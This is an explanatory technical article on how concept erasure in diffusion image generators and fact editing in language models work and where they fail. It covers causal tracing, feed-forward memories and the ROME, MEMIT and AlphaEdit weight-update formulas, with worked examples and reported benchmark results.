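# Concept erasure in image models and fact editing in language models: how they work and where they fail

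## What is changed when a trained model is edited

Concept erasure and fact editing both change the weights of a trained neural network, which are the numbers set during training that the network uses to compute every output. Concept erasure changes an image generator so that it stops producing one chosen thing, such as pictures in the style of Van Gogh, while the rest of its output stays the same. Fact editing changes a language model so that it gives a new answer for one fact. A common demonstration changes the model's answer for the location of the Space Needle, an observation tower, from Seattle to Paris.

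People want to edit facts in language models mostly because the facts have changed or the model learned them incorrectly. *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models* (Zhu, Rawat and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of the marathon world record. A model trained while Eliud Kipchoge held it will keep naming him after someone else has run faster. The paper also mentions social biases, and sensitive details that a model has memorised by accident, as reasons for editing. *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (De Cao, Aziz and Titov, 2021) includes an example of a question-answering model that gives "Namibia" as the capital of Namibia. With image generators, the concern is more about content and ownership than truth. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) aims to prevent sexually explicit images and the imitation of artists. Users of Stable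 Diffusion, an openly released generator, had found that a prompt asking for art in a named person's style could mimic that person's work, and several artists had sued its makers.

Language model editing came before image erasure. Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues (2020), in *Editable Neural Networks*, trained networks so that a few small weight adjustments could later correct a single mistake, but they tested this on image classification and translation, not on facts. Zhu and colleagues turned to factual knowledge at the end of that year. De Cao and colleagues then trained a second network to predict the weight change, so the model itself needed no special preparation, and *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021) continued this approach. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, computed the weight change from a formula. Image erasers followed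 in 2023, partly from the same people (David Bau is an author of both the Meng and the Gandikota papers). Kim and Qi (2025) tabulated 26 of them in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*.

### From noise to picture

The image generators in question are diffusion models. During training, the developer takes an image, adds a known amount of random noise to it, and adjusts the network until it can predict the noise. To make a new picture, one starts from pure noise, has the network predict the noise in it, removes some of that, and repeats until an image is left. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, made this cheaper by running it on a compressed version of the image, the latent, which a separate decoder expands into pixels at the end. Their design became the basis of Stable Diffusion.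 The training objective is short:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\|^2\,\right]$$

Here $z_t$ is the latent at noise level $t$, $\epsilon$ is the added noise, $c$ is the prompt, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the prediction of the network with weights $\theta$. Van Gogh's style exists in the network as a tendency to predict the noise somewhat differently when his name is in the prompt. An erasure method has to change that tendency, since the procedure doesn't look up stored pictures.

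The name gets into the network in two stages. A text encoder, itself a neural network, turns the prompt into a sequence of vectors, roughly one for each word or piece of a word. Cross-attention layers then bring those vectors into the image network:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

$$Q = W_Q\,\varphi(z_t), \qquad K = W_K\,\tau(y), \qquad V = W_V\,\tau(y)$$

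The queries $Q$ come from the half-finished image, $\varphi(z_t)$, with one query for each location. The keys $K$ and values $V$ come from the encoded prompt, $\tau(y)$, and $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. For each location, the layer compares the query with every key, uses a softmax to turn the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values using those weights. For a patch of sky, the value for "Gogh" may get a large weight and the value for "the" a small one. The text enters the layer only through $W_K$ and $W_V$, which is why a family of erasure methods edits only these two matrices.

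But the prompt is not the only source of what appears in the picture. Gandikota and colleagues compared two similar images of cars, one generated from a prompt containing the word "car" and the other from a prompt without it. The cross-attention layers contributed to the car only when the prompt contained the word, while the self-attention layers, in which parts of the image exchange information, contributed in both cases. Changing only the cross-attention layers may therefore leave much of a concept untouched.

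One more device matters, because several erasure methods reuse it. A network that merely follows its training tends to follow the prompt loosely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, proposed blanking out the prompt at random during training, so that the same network can predict noise both with a prompt and without one. At each step of generation one then computes both predictions and exaggerates the difference:

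$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t) + \alpha\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t)\big]$$

With $\alpha = 1$ the result is the prediction with the prompt. With $\alpha$ above 1 the picture moves further in the direction the prompt was already pushing it, and the pictures become less varied. (Ho and Salimans use a weight $w$ instead, where $\alpha = 1 + w$.) The technique spread quickly, and *Generative Models* (2026), an overview, lists GLIDE, DALL-E 2, Imagen and the Stable Diffusion series among the models that use it. The term in brackets is in effect the network's estimate of what "Van Gogh" adds to a picture, and subtracting it pushes the picture away from his style.

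This description best fits the earlier versions of Stable Diffusion, and Gandikota and colleagues did most of their work on version 1.4. Later work also covers other generators. *GrOCE* (2025) shows results on Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.0, and *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (2026) cites an eraser for "single-stream" diffusion transformers, which pass text and image through the same layers and have no separate cross-attention layer to edit.

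### From prompt to next word

The language models considered here are transformers, an architecture that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for translation. Such a model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and, for each position, outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Given "The Space Needle is located in the city of", a working model puts most of the probability on "Seattle". The model generates longer text one token at a time, with each chosen token appended to the input for the next run.

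Inside, each token starts as a vector, and a stack of layers revises it. Meng and colleagues write the revision at layer $l$ for token $i$ as a sum:

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

The term $a$ comes from attention, which works much as it does in the image model, except that the queries, keys and values all come from the text and a token can receive information only from itself and earlier tokens. The term $m$ comes from the feed-forward block, which transforms each token's vector separately, using two weight matrices with a simple nonlinear function between them. The model makes its prediction from the last token's vector after the last layer. By then, some part of the model must have turned "Space Needle" and "city" into "Seattle", and a fact editor has to find weights it can change so that the result is "Paris" instead.

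### Why a model is not a database

In the editing literature a fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). An edit replaces the object. Zhu and colleagues state the goal for many facts at once: if the model holds a collection of facts $\mathcal{F}$, and the editor wants to replace the subset $\mathcal{S}$ with new facts $\mathcal{M}$, the edited model should hold

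$$\mathcal{F}' = (\mathcal{F} \setminus \mathcal{S}) \cup \mathcal{M}$$

That reads like a routine database update, and in a database it would be one. The Space Needle's city would sit in one field of one record, and overwriting the field would leave the other records alone. A network has no such field. In Zhu and colleagues' account each fact lies spread over a large number of weights, and each weight bears on a large number of facts. Sinitsin and colleagues make the more general point that in most architectures a prediction for a single input depends on all the parameters. (Meng and colleagues have since argued for a much more local picture, at least for the step at which the model recalls a fact about a subject.)

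When Zhu and colleagues continued training a model on the changed facts with no further precautions, it became accurate on those facts, but its accuracy on the others fell to almost zero. There is also no reliable way to look up what a model knows. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) points out that a model's answers depend on how a question is phrased, which makes its knowledge hard even to catalogue. Meng and colleagues found that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need two separate edits, although a reader would see them as a single fact.

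Erasing a concept has the same difficulties, plus the difficulty of defining the concept. In *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations*, Xie, Liu and Zhang (2025) count concrete objects, visual styles, abstract notions like "freedom" and sensitive categories like violence as concepts. They say that erasure methods assume such things are at least partly separable inside the network, which is probably a better assumption for the Eiffel Tower than for freedom. For Kim and Qi, the aim of erasure is that the generator, given a prompt containing the concept, returns no image typical of it. This doesn't specify what the generator should draw instead, so many methods choose a substitute, called an anchor concept, and redirect the prompt toward it, for example from "Van Gogh" to "painting".

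### Filters, refusals and retraining

One can also meet a condition on outputs without changing the weights. An input filter blocks prompts that mention Van Gogh, and an output filter inspects the finished picture and withholds it. For language models, the equivalent is a lookup table that overrides the model on known bad questions, but Sinitsin and colleagues note that this fails when someone rephrases the question. Filters need few resources, and a company that runs the model on its own servers can keep them in place. They are much less effective for a model that anyone can download. The first Stable Diffusion release came with a filter for explicit images, but users could switch it off because the code and weights were public.

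Weight changes were supposed to fill this gap. Gandikota and colleagues claimed that their erasure "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". That claim has not held up. Kim and Qi's survey covers a range of attacks that bypass erasure, and *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) concludes that some methods suppress a concept by steering generation around it, while others remove it.

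Refusal training also alters the weights, but this further training aims to make a chat model decline a class of requests, such as those for a private person's address. A model that declines to say where the Space Needle is has not learned a new answer, and the training does not target the link between the tower and Seattle. It teaches the model a rule about how to respond, usually to a whole category of requests, whereas an edit covers one fact.

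The most drastic option is to retrain from scratch: take the unwanted material out of the training data, or correct it, and train a new model. This is the usual standard of comparison for removal, since a model never trained on the material cannot retain it. But retraining takes a great deal of computation, and filtering the data may not fully remove the unwanted content. Training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on data filtered to exclude explicit images took 150,000 GPU-hours. On a benchmark of 4,703 prompts prone to inappropriate results, Gandikota and colleagues still counted 417 images with exposed body parts from version 2.0, compared with 796 from version 1.4. For facts, Zhu and colleagues observe that just finding every sentence in the training text that implies the old answer is hard. For a painter's style, it is not even clear which images to leave out, because the style may have come from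 a large and unknown part of the data, including other people's imitations.

Researchers use these terms more loosely than this suggests. Kim and Qi count methods that intervene only during image generation as concept erasure. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) include methods that keep new facts in an external store and leave the model unchanged as knowledge editing. The hard questions about damage and permanence arise mainly for changes to the weights.

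### Four questions to ask of any change

Researchers have given the tests of an edit many names, but they come down to efficacy, generalisation, specificity and durability.

| | Van Gogh's style erased | Space Needle moved to Paris | Other names in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Efficacy**: does the change work on the very prompt for which it was made? | "A village by Van Gogh" gives a picture without his manner | "The Space Needle is in the city of" gives "Paris" | reliability, success rate |
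| **Generalisation**: does it work on rewordings? | So does "a village as the painter of *Starry Night* would have done it" | "Where would I go to see the Space Needle?" also gives Paris | equivalence accuracy, paraphrase score |
| **Specificity**: does everything else stay as it was? | Monet still looks like Monet | Other Seattle landmarks stay in Seattle | locality, retain accuracy, neighbourhood score |
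| **Durability**: does it last? | The style stays away after further training | The answer survives later edits and training | sometimes part of reliability |

An editing method can succeed on nearly all the original prompts yet fail on rewordings or damage what the model knows about neighbouring subjects. Meng and colleagues inserted thousands of false facts, one at a time, into GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Plain further training on the new statement succeeded on 100 per cent of the original prompts and 87.9 per cent of the rewordings, but the model's accuracy on neighbouring subjects fell from 78.1 to 40.4 per cent. When they capped how far the weights could move, success on the original prompts hardly changed (99.1 per cent) and accuracy on neighbouring subjects was much higher (70.3 per cent), but success on rewordings fell to 48.7 per cent. The test was also lenient,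 since an edit counted as a success whenever the new object became more probable than the old one, even if a third answer was more probable than both.

Measured specificity depends heavily on which other facts are tested. On an older test that checks an edit against randomly chosen unrelated facts, the same plain training lowered accuracy only from 24.2 to 23.2 per cent. The damage was to neighbouring facts, which a random sample seldom includes. Specificity is also hard to define, because some other facts should change with the edit. If the Space Needle is in Paris, it is in France, so an edited model that still places it in the United States has preserved something it should have changed. De Cao and colleagues allow for this in their definition, under which a prediction should change only if one of the revised facts influences it, but they measure preservation on simply a sample of other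 inputs.

Researchers were late to test whether edits last. None of the four measures that De Cao and colleagues proposed in 2021 covers durability, and Meng and colleagues edited one fact at a time and tested the result immediately. In real use, corrections would arrive week after week, and other people would train the model further for their own purposes. Ren and colleagues therefore score a model after a sequence of updates, and count an early edit as reliable only if it still holds at the end.

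## What a stored fact is and where in the model it sits

In fact editing, a model counts as storing a fact if it supplies the correct object when a prompt gives it the subject and the relation. Papers differ on how reliably it must do so. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) kept the facts that its model completed correctly, while *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) drew some of its test facts from those for which the model gave the right answer a probability above 50 per cent. Both criteria test the model's output, so passing them does not show where in the weights the fact sits, or whether it sits in any one place.

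A stored fact in this sense is narrower than most of what a model learns. A concept such as Van Gogh's style has no single right answer and is part of many facts and pictures. A skill such as translation has to work on sentences the model has never seen, so no list of triples covers it. A memorised passage is a fixed sequence of words, and a model might recite a sentence about the Space Needle yet fail to answer a question about the same fact in different words. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) says the field concentrates on facts because they have a clear unit, a definite target output and established measures. It treats it as an open question whether findings about where facts are stored apply to other kinds of learning. Meng and colleagues did not test logical, spatial or numerical knowledge.

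Even for facts, the definition is awkward. It counts the sentence about Seattle's landmark and its reverse as two facts, which need separate edits, and a model can have one without the other. It splits an event such as the sinking of the *Titanic* into four or more triples, including its date, place, cause and death toll, and doesn't require them to agree after one is edited. Inference is probably the worst problem. A model that completes "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German" may have learned exactly that, or it may infer it from her having been a German politician. The output is the same either way, but an edit that overwrites the answer may leave the inference intact.

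### The feed-forward layer as a memory

Most fact editors change the feed-forward blocks, which hold about two-thirds of a transformer's weights. The reason goes back to Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, who read the block's first matrix as a set of keys and its second as a set of values (not the keys and values of attention):

$$\text{FF}(x) = f(xK^\top)\,V = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\,v_i$$

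The layer compares the incoming vector $x$ with every key $k_i$, which gives each key a score. The function $f$ typically sets negative scores to zero, and the output is the sum of the values $v_i$, each weighted by its key's score. So a key is a pattern the layer can detect, and its value is what the layer adds when that pattern occurs.

Geva and colleagues sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and retrieved, for each, the 25 sentence openings in the training text that activated it most. Graduate students found at least one recognisable pattern for every key. The patterns in the lower layers mostly involved wording, such as ending in "substitutes", while those in the upper layers mostly involved topics, such as television shows. The values were harder to interpret. When the researchers converted each value into a ranking of possible next words, its top word matched the word that followed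 the key's strongest example at most 3.5 per cent of the time. That is far above chance (0.0004 per cent), but too low to treat the keys and values as a table of facts. A typical input also activated between 10 and 50 per cent of a layer's 4,096 keys, and in at least 68 per cent of cases the layer's top word was not the top word of any single value.

Meng and colleagues work with a coarser version, in which the whole second matrix $W$ is the memory. It maps a vector $k$ that represents the subject to a vector $v$ that carries the subject's properties, so $Wk = v$. Their editor, ROME, changes $W$ at one chosen layer so that the same $k$ gives a new $v$. This picture is still current. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026) assumes that facts sit mainly in feed-forward layers, though *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*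 (2025) more cautiously calls retrieval of knowledge one interpretation of what the layer does.

### Causal tracing

A transformer has dozens of feed-forward blocks, so an editor has to choose among them. Meng and colleagues developed causal tracing for this. It runs the model three times on one prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model answers "Seattle", and the researcher records every internal state.
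2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" before the first layer. With the subject blurred, the model usually loses the answer.
3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but at one token and one layer the researcher puts back the state from the clean run and lets the computation continue from there.

The measurements are differences in the probability of the right answer $o$:

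$$\text{total effect} = P_{\text{clean}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = P_{\text{restored}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$$

In an example from Hase and colleagues, noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring one state raised it back to 0.5, that state's indirect effect would be about 0.5. Repeating the third run for every token and layer shows which states matter.

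Meng and colleagues averaged such maps over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points, and restoring a single state, at layer 15 on the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of them. Restoring only feed-forward outputs at that token recovered at most 6.6 points, and restoring only attention outputs at most 1.6. States just before the answer also mattered, as expected, because the model computes its prediction from them. When the researchers froze the feed-forward outputs at their corrupted values, restoring states in the lowest layers no longer helped. The early states therefore seem to affect the answer through the feed-forward blocks in the middle of the network.

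Restoring a single feed-forward output does very little, so researchers usually restore a window of neighbouring layers together, often five or ten. This limits how precisely the method can locate a fact.

### From where the answer returns to where to edit

The case for editing at the traced layers runs as follows:

1. Restoring the middle feed-forward outputs at the end of the subject's name brings the answer back.
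2. So the weights that produce those outputs store the fact.
3. So an editor should change those weights.

Causal tracing measures only how well restoring a model's hidden states recovers the answer. Meng and colleagues treated the claim that the fact is stored at those states' location as a hypothesis, and tested it by applying ROME at different layers and tokens. Edits worked best at the last subject token and generalised best around layer 18, close to the layer where causal tracing had found the largest effect. They took these results as confirmation of the hypothesis.

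Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing an individual fact predicts where that fact is best edited. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly, traced each one, and edited it separately at nine different layers. Many facts traced to layers 1–3 or 16–20, but editing them within layers 4–9, the range that the standard editors change, still worked. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8 per cent.

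Those two percentages are weaker evidence against tracing than they look, because ROME scored above 96 per cent on average at every tested layer except the last. There was little variation to explain, and much of the layer effect probably comes from the last layer. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other tasks, including erasing a fact, strengthening it, and making the model give the right answer to the noisy prompt that tracing uses. Across these, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variance on average. That left much of the variance unexplained, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing and editing matched best on the noisy-prompt task, which has little practical use.

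Hase and colleagues' explanation is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". Information builds up over many layers, and a strong enough change at one of them can override what the others contribute. On this view, tracing shows where information about the fact is present during a run, but not where changing the weights would work best. They still credit tracing with showing the importance of the last subject token. They tested short English prompts on two fairly small models and caution against applying the result much beyond that.

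If edits succeed in many places, a successful edit is also weak evidence of where the fact was stored. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) shows this for truthfulness in general rather than for single facts. An earlier method had identified 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads as responsible for truthful answering, and steering those heads worked better than steering random ones. But when Wang and Veitch computed the best possible intervention for each set, the random heads often did just as well. They also tested 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, and five of them were each enough to get the same effect.

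The traced location is not very stable either. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris traced to layer 12, 16 or 20 depending on the prompt's wording, and a fact about the Space Needle traced to layer 14 or 18. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen-based models, early attention layers contribute more at the last subject token than the feed-forward blocks do.

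In the main reply to Hase and colleagues, Guo and colleagues defend localisation but give up causal tracing. They agree that edits confined to the traced components often do no better than updating the whole model. They argue that methods that track only the final output tend to find the parts that extract and format an answer, and miss the parts that look it up. To find the lookup, they trained simple classifiers to read the sports of a set of athletes from the model's internal states, and chose the feed-forward layers where the classifiers' accuracy rose fastest. Edits made by training only those layers carried over much better to multiple-choice questions. When they then retrained the edited models on half of the original answers, the models recovered about 20 per cent of the other half, against as much as 63 per cent after edits at traced layers. This is decent evidence that location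 can affect how thoroughly an edit removes the old answer, which Hase and colleagues did not measure. However, the retraining result comes from one task. On the others, the old answers came back too easily or hardly at all, whichever layers had been edited.

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) offer a reason why the search for a single place where a fact is stored keeps failing. They looked for the smallest set of layers that has to process the subject's name before the model can answer. They gave every other layer data about a different person, such as Bill Gates in place of Angela Merkel, and counted a layer as unnecessary if the model still answered "German". In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, most facts needed several layers, often not adjacent ones. Most facts also had at least one alternative route through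 deeper layers. An edit may therefore succeed because it interrupts a necessary step, even if the fact is not stored where the edit is made.

The editing method *Moir* (2026) still picks its layers by causal tracing. Other methods try several ranges of layers and keep the one where edits work best, which is safer on the present evidence.

### The same search in image models

Causal tracing has a counterpart for image generators. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (Lee, Kim and Hwang, 2026) recounts how Basu and colleagues traced CLIP, the text encoder of Stable Diffusion, in 2023. Basu's team found that, for various visual attributes, the first block was the only one that mattered when restored. They then built Diff-QuickFix, an eraser that uses a formula to change one matrix in that block.

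Lee and colleagues tested edits at this location, the encoder's first block. On prompts that tend to produce nudity, Diff-QuickFix cut the rate of unsafe images from 24.81 to 7.09 per cent, but it also lowered the score for how well ordinary images matched their prompts from 0.310 to 0.273. A harsher variant, which pushed the first block's output for the target concept toward random vectors, lowered the unsafe rate to 0.75 per cent and the matching score to 0.187. The matching score probably fell because the first block holds partial features that many concepts share, which the encoder combines into a definite meaning only in later blocks.

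Their own method, HiRM, therefore changes weights in one place and measures the result in another. It trains only the first block, but toward a goal set at the last one:

$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\|h_t^{(\text{last})} - c\,\hat r_t\right\|^2$$

Here $h_t^{(\text{last})}$ is the last block's output for token $t$ of a prompt with the target concept, $\hat r_t$ is a random direction, $c$ sets the strength, and $T$ is the number of tokens. In a second version, the goal is the output for an anchor concept, such as "painting" for Van Gogh. Lee and colleagues report a better balance between erasing and preserving, and the altered encoder also worked in Flux, a newer generator, without more training. However, the image network keeps its original weights, including whatever it learned about painting like Van Gogh.

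### Facts in diffusion language models

Masked diffusion language models, a newer type, start with hidden tokens and fill them in over several passes instead of writing from left to right, and every token can draw on text on both sides. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, traced two of them, LLaDA and Dream, alongside conventional models of the same size. The effect again peaked in the early-to-middle feed-forward blocks at the last subject token, but it was weaker and more spread out. The best layers for editing overlapped with the layers found by tracing but did not match them exactly, so Park and Jo chose which layers to edit by trying them directly.

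*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (Guo, Mao and Guo, October 2026) suggests that the mechanism differs even though the location is shared. The study corrupted prompts by masking the subject, because these models are trained on masked text, and scored recovery from 0 to 1. In LLaDA, restoring the first attention layer gave 0.238, restoring feed-forward blocks 1 to 8 gave 0.781, and restoring both gave 0.943. No single feed-forward block gave more than about 0.03. A second peak in later layers was an artefact of restoring ten layers at a time, so older maps made the same way may contain similar artefacts.

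They then restricted what the subject's tokens could attend to in the first layer. When those tokens could attend only to the words of the relation, 84 per cent of that layer's effect remained. The model therefore mixes information from "is located in" into its representation of "Space Needle" before it looks anything up. A left-to-right model cannot do this when the relation comes after the subject, because the subject's tokens cannot receive information from later words. It looks up the subject more or less without the relation and selects the relevant property afterwards.

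In a diffusion model, each wording of a question produces a somewhat different key, so an edit fitted to one sentence may miss the others. The same mechanism also works in reverse, with the lookup happening at the object when the object is visible and the subject is hidden. Guo, Mao and Guo used this to build an editor that fits one statement under many maskings and in both directions. Its accuracy on reversed questions rose from 22.4 to 63.2 per cent in LLaDA and from 20.3 to 83.6 per cent in Dream. Published editors for left-to-right models gained less than three points on such questions, although this comparison involves different models as well as different editors.

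## Changing a fact by a calculated weight update

Edits to the middle feed-forward layers usually succeed regardless of where a fact is stored, and these layers are simple enough that the weight change can be calculated with a formula instead of learned by training. For example, to make a model output that the Space Needle is in Paris, an editor has to change $W$, the second matrix of a feed-forward block, so that it returns a new value $v$ for the subject's key $k$ and nearly the same values as before for every other key.

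### ROME: one fact

ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing, treats this as a constrained problem. Let $\Delta$ be the change to $W$, and let the columns of $K$ be the keys that ordinary text produces. Then $\Delta K$ is the amount by which the edit disturbs ordinary outputs, and the problem is

$$\text{minimise } \|\Delta K\|^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad (W+\Delta)\,k = v$$

The solution takes three steps:

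1. Attach a vector of Lagrange multipliers, $L$, to the constraint and set the derivative with respect to $\Delta$ to zero. This gives $\Delta KK^\top = Lk^\top$.
2. Write $C = KK^\top$. This matrix is symmetric, so if it has an inverse, $\Delta = L\,(C^{-1}k)^\top$.
3. Put this $\Delta$ into the constraint and solve for $L$.

The result is

$$W_{\text{new}} = W + L\,(C^{-1}k)^\top, \qquad L = \frac{v - Wk}{(C^{-1}k)^\top k}$$

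Meng and colleagues reach the same formula by assuming that training had already made $W$ the best least-squares fit to its keys and values. The change to $W$ is "rank one" because every row is a multiple of the same vector, $(C^{-1}k)^\top$. The output for another key $k'$ changes by $L$ times the number $(C^{-1}k)^\top k'$, so it stays the same when that number is zero.

The formula needs only the uncentred covariance of the keys, $C$, and not the full list of keys behind a trained model, which nobody has. $C$ measures how heavily ordinary text uses each direction. Meng and colleagues estimate it once from a sample of Wikipedia text. An average over the sample is enough because the overall scale of $C$ cancels out.

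A case with two dimensions shows what $C$ does. Let $W$ be the identity matrix, so that every key returns itself, and let $C = \text{diag}(4, 1)$, as if ordinary text had produced the key $(1,0)$ four times and $(0,1)$ once. The edit should make $k = (1,1)$ return $v = (3,1)$. Then

$$C^{-1}k = (0.25,\ 1), \qquad (C^{-1}k)^\top k = 1.25, \qquad L = \frac{(2,\ 0)}{1.25} = (1.6,\ 0)$$

$$W_{\text{new}} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0.4 & 1.6\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1.4 & 1.6\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

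The new matrix maps $(1,1)$ to $(3,1)$ as required. It moves the output for the common key $(1,0)$ by 0.4 and the output for the rare key $(0,1)$ by 1.6. With the identity in place of $C$, the same edit would move both outputs by 1. Summed over the five ordinary keys, the squared disturbance is 3.2 with $C$ and 5 with the identity.

In a real model, the editor first has to find $k$ and $v$. To find $k$, it runs the model on the subject's name after each of 50 short random openings, records the input to $W$ at the last token of the name, and averages the results, because this vector varies somewhat with the preceding text. To find $v$, it keeps the weights fixed and uses gradient descent to search for an output of the block that makes the model answer "Paris" after those same openings. A second term in the objective penalises changes in how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that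 the model still describes it as a tower. Only the last step, calculating the weight update from $k$ and $v$, is closed-form.

In GPT-2 XL, ROME succeeded on 100 per cent of the original prompts and 96.4 per cent of the rewordings in CounterFact, the set of false facts that Meng and colleagues built for such tests. Accuracy on neighbouring subjects fell only from 78.1 to 75.4 per cent. The harmonic mean of the three scores was 89.2, compared with 66.9 for the better of the two forms of further training described earlier. In GPT-J, ROME's mean was 91.5. In one example, the edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine. The edited model then credited him with inventing the first vaccine and, as before the edit, described Robert Millikan, another physicist, as working in astronomy. Fifteen volunteers compared texts from the edited models. They were 1.8 times more likely to find ROME's texts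 consistent with the new fact than those from the capped training, but they found ROME's somewhat less fluent.

These results date from 2022 and are now out of date. Meng and colleagues designed ROME to study how models store facts, one fact at a time. The scores also depend on a lenient measure of success. Later editing methods kept the formula's structure but changed what it preserves.

### MEMIT: thousands of facts at once

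MEMIT, the method of *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, inserts many facts in one calculation. Stack the new keys as columns of $K_1$ and the wanted values as columns of $V_1$. ROME demands that the new key return exactly the new value, whereas MEMIT, as *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, relaxes this to a least-squares goal and adds the errors on new and old keys together:

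$$\text{minimise } \|(W+\Delta)K_1 - V_1\|^2 + \|\Delta K_0\|^2$$

where $K_0$ holds the old keys. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\Delta = R\,K_1^\top\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}, \qquad R = V_1 - WK_1, \qquad C_0 = K_0K_0^\top$$

$R$ is the error that the unedited matrix makes on the new facts. In practice, $C_0$ is the average of $kk^\top$ over sample text, multiplied by a constant, typically 15,000, as though the layer had 15,000 average keys to protect. The scale does matter here, because it sets the weight of the old keys relative to the new ones. In the two-dimensional case, with $C_0 = \text{diag}(4,1)$ and the one new fact counting as much as one old key, MEMIT makes only part of the edit, mapping $(1,1)$ to about $(2.11, 1)$ instead of $(3,1)$, but it changes the output for the common key by only 0.22.

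MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J), on the reasoning that small changes do less harm than one large one. It first uses gradient descent to find the vector that layer 8 would have to output for the model to give the new answer. Layer 3 then supplies a sixth of the difference between the current output and that vector, layer 4 supplies a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. MEMIT reruns the model after editing each layer, because a change in one layer alters the inputs to the next.

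After 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, MEMIT succeeded on 98.9 per cent of the original prompts and 88.6 per cent of the rewordings, while accuracy on neighbouring subjects fell from 83.5 to 73.7 per cent. Its combined score was 85.8 in GPT-J and 82.0 in the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. ROME scored 50.3 after 10,000 successive edits and had begun to degrade at 32. ROME generalised better to rewordings when there were few edits, probably because of its exact constraint. MEMIT's results are also from 2022, and researchers now use it mainly as a baseline and a source of formulas.

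The method assumes that different facts have different keys. But Apple's chief executive and its headquarters share a subject, so their keys are almost the same, and if an editor changes both facts, least squares produces a compromise between the two values. A later variant, MEMIT-Merge, searches for a single value that gives both answers. Liu, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, found that such edits worked in the sentence form used for the edit but often failed when the user asked for the same fact with a question or an instruction. They attribute part of this failure to $C$.

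They start from the side effect in the small example, where dividing by $C$ strengthened the edit along directions that ordinary text seldom uses. A new wording shifts the subject's key only slightly (the cosine similarity between wordings was 0.88 to 0.92), but $C^{-1}$ amplifies the shift if it falls along a rare direction. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, rewording moved the edited output by about 26.1 units on average, but with joint edits the model lost the answer beyond about 23.3. Replacing $C$ with the identity matrix reduced the movement to 17.4. They say the replacement is safe because the keys of different subjects are nearly orthogonal (cosine about 0.04) and so hardly interfere anyway.

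This is a good argument against $C$ for several facts about one subject, but a weaker one against $C$ in general. An edit of a single isolated fact tolerated a movement of 92.9 units, far more than rewording caused. An average similarity of 0.04 between subjects is also weak evidence about the closest pairs, such as two Seattle landmarks, which are most at risk. Meng and colleagues chose CounterFact's neighbouring subjects because they expected those subjects' keys to lie close to the edited one.

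### AlphaEdit: changes that avoid the old keys

MEMIT trades new facts against old ones. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, try to avoid the trade by allowing only changes that have no effect on the old keys. They collect keys from 100,000 facts in Wikipedia, compute $K_0K_0^\top$, and split it into its eigenvectors, the independent directions that the keys use, each with an eigenvalue that measures how much they use it. Directions with an eigenvalue below 0.01 count as unused. If $\hat U$ holds those directions as columns, then

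$$P = \hat U \hat U^\top$$

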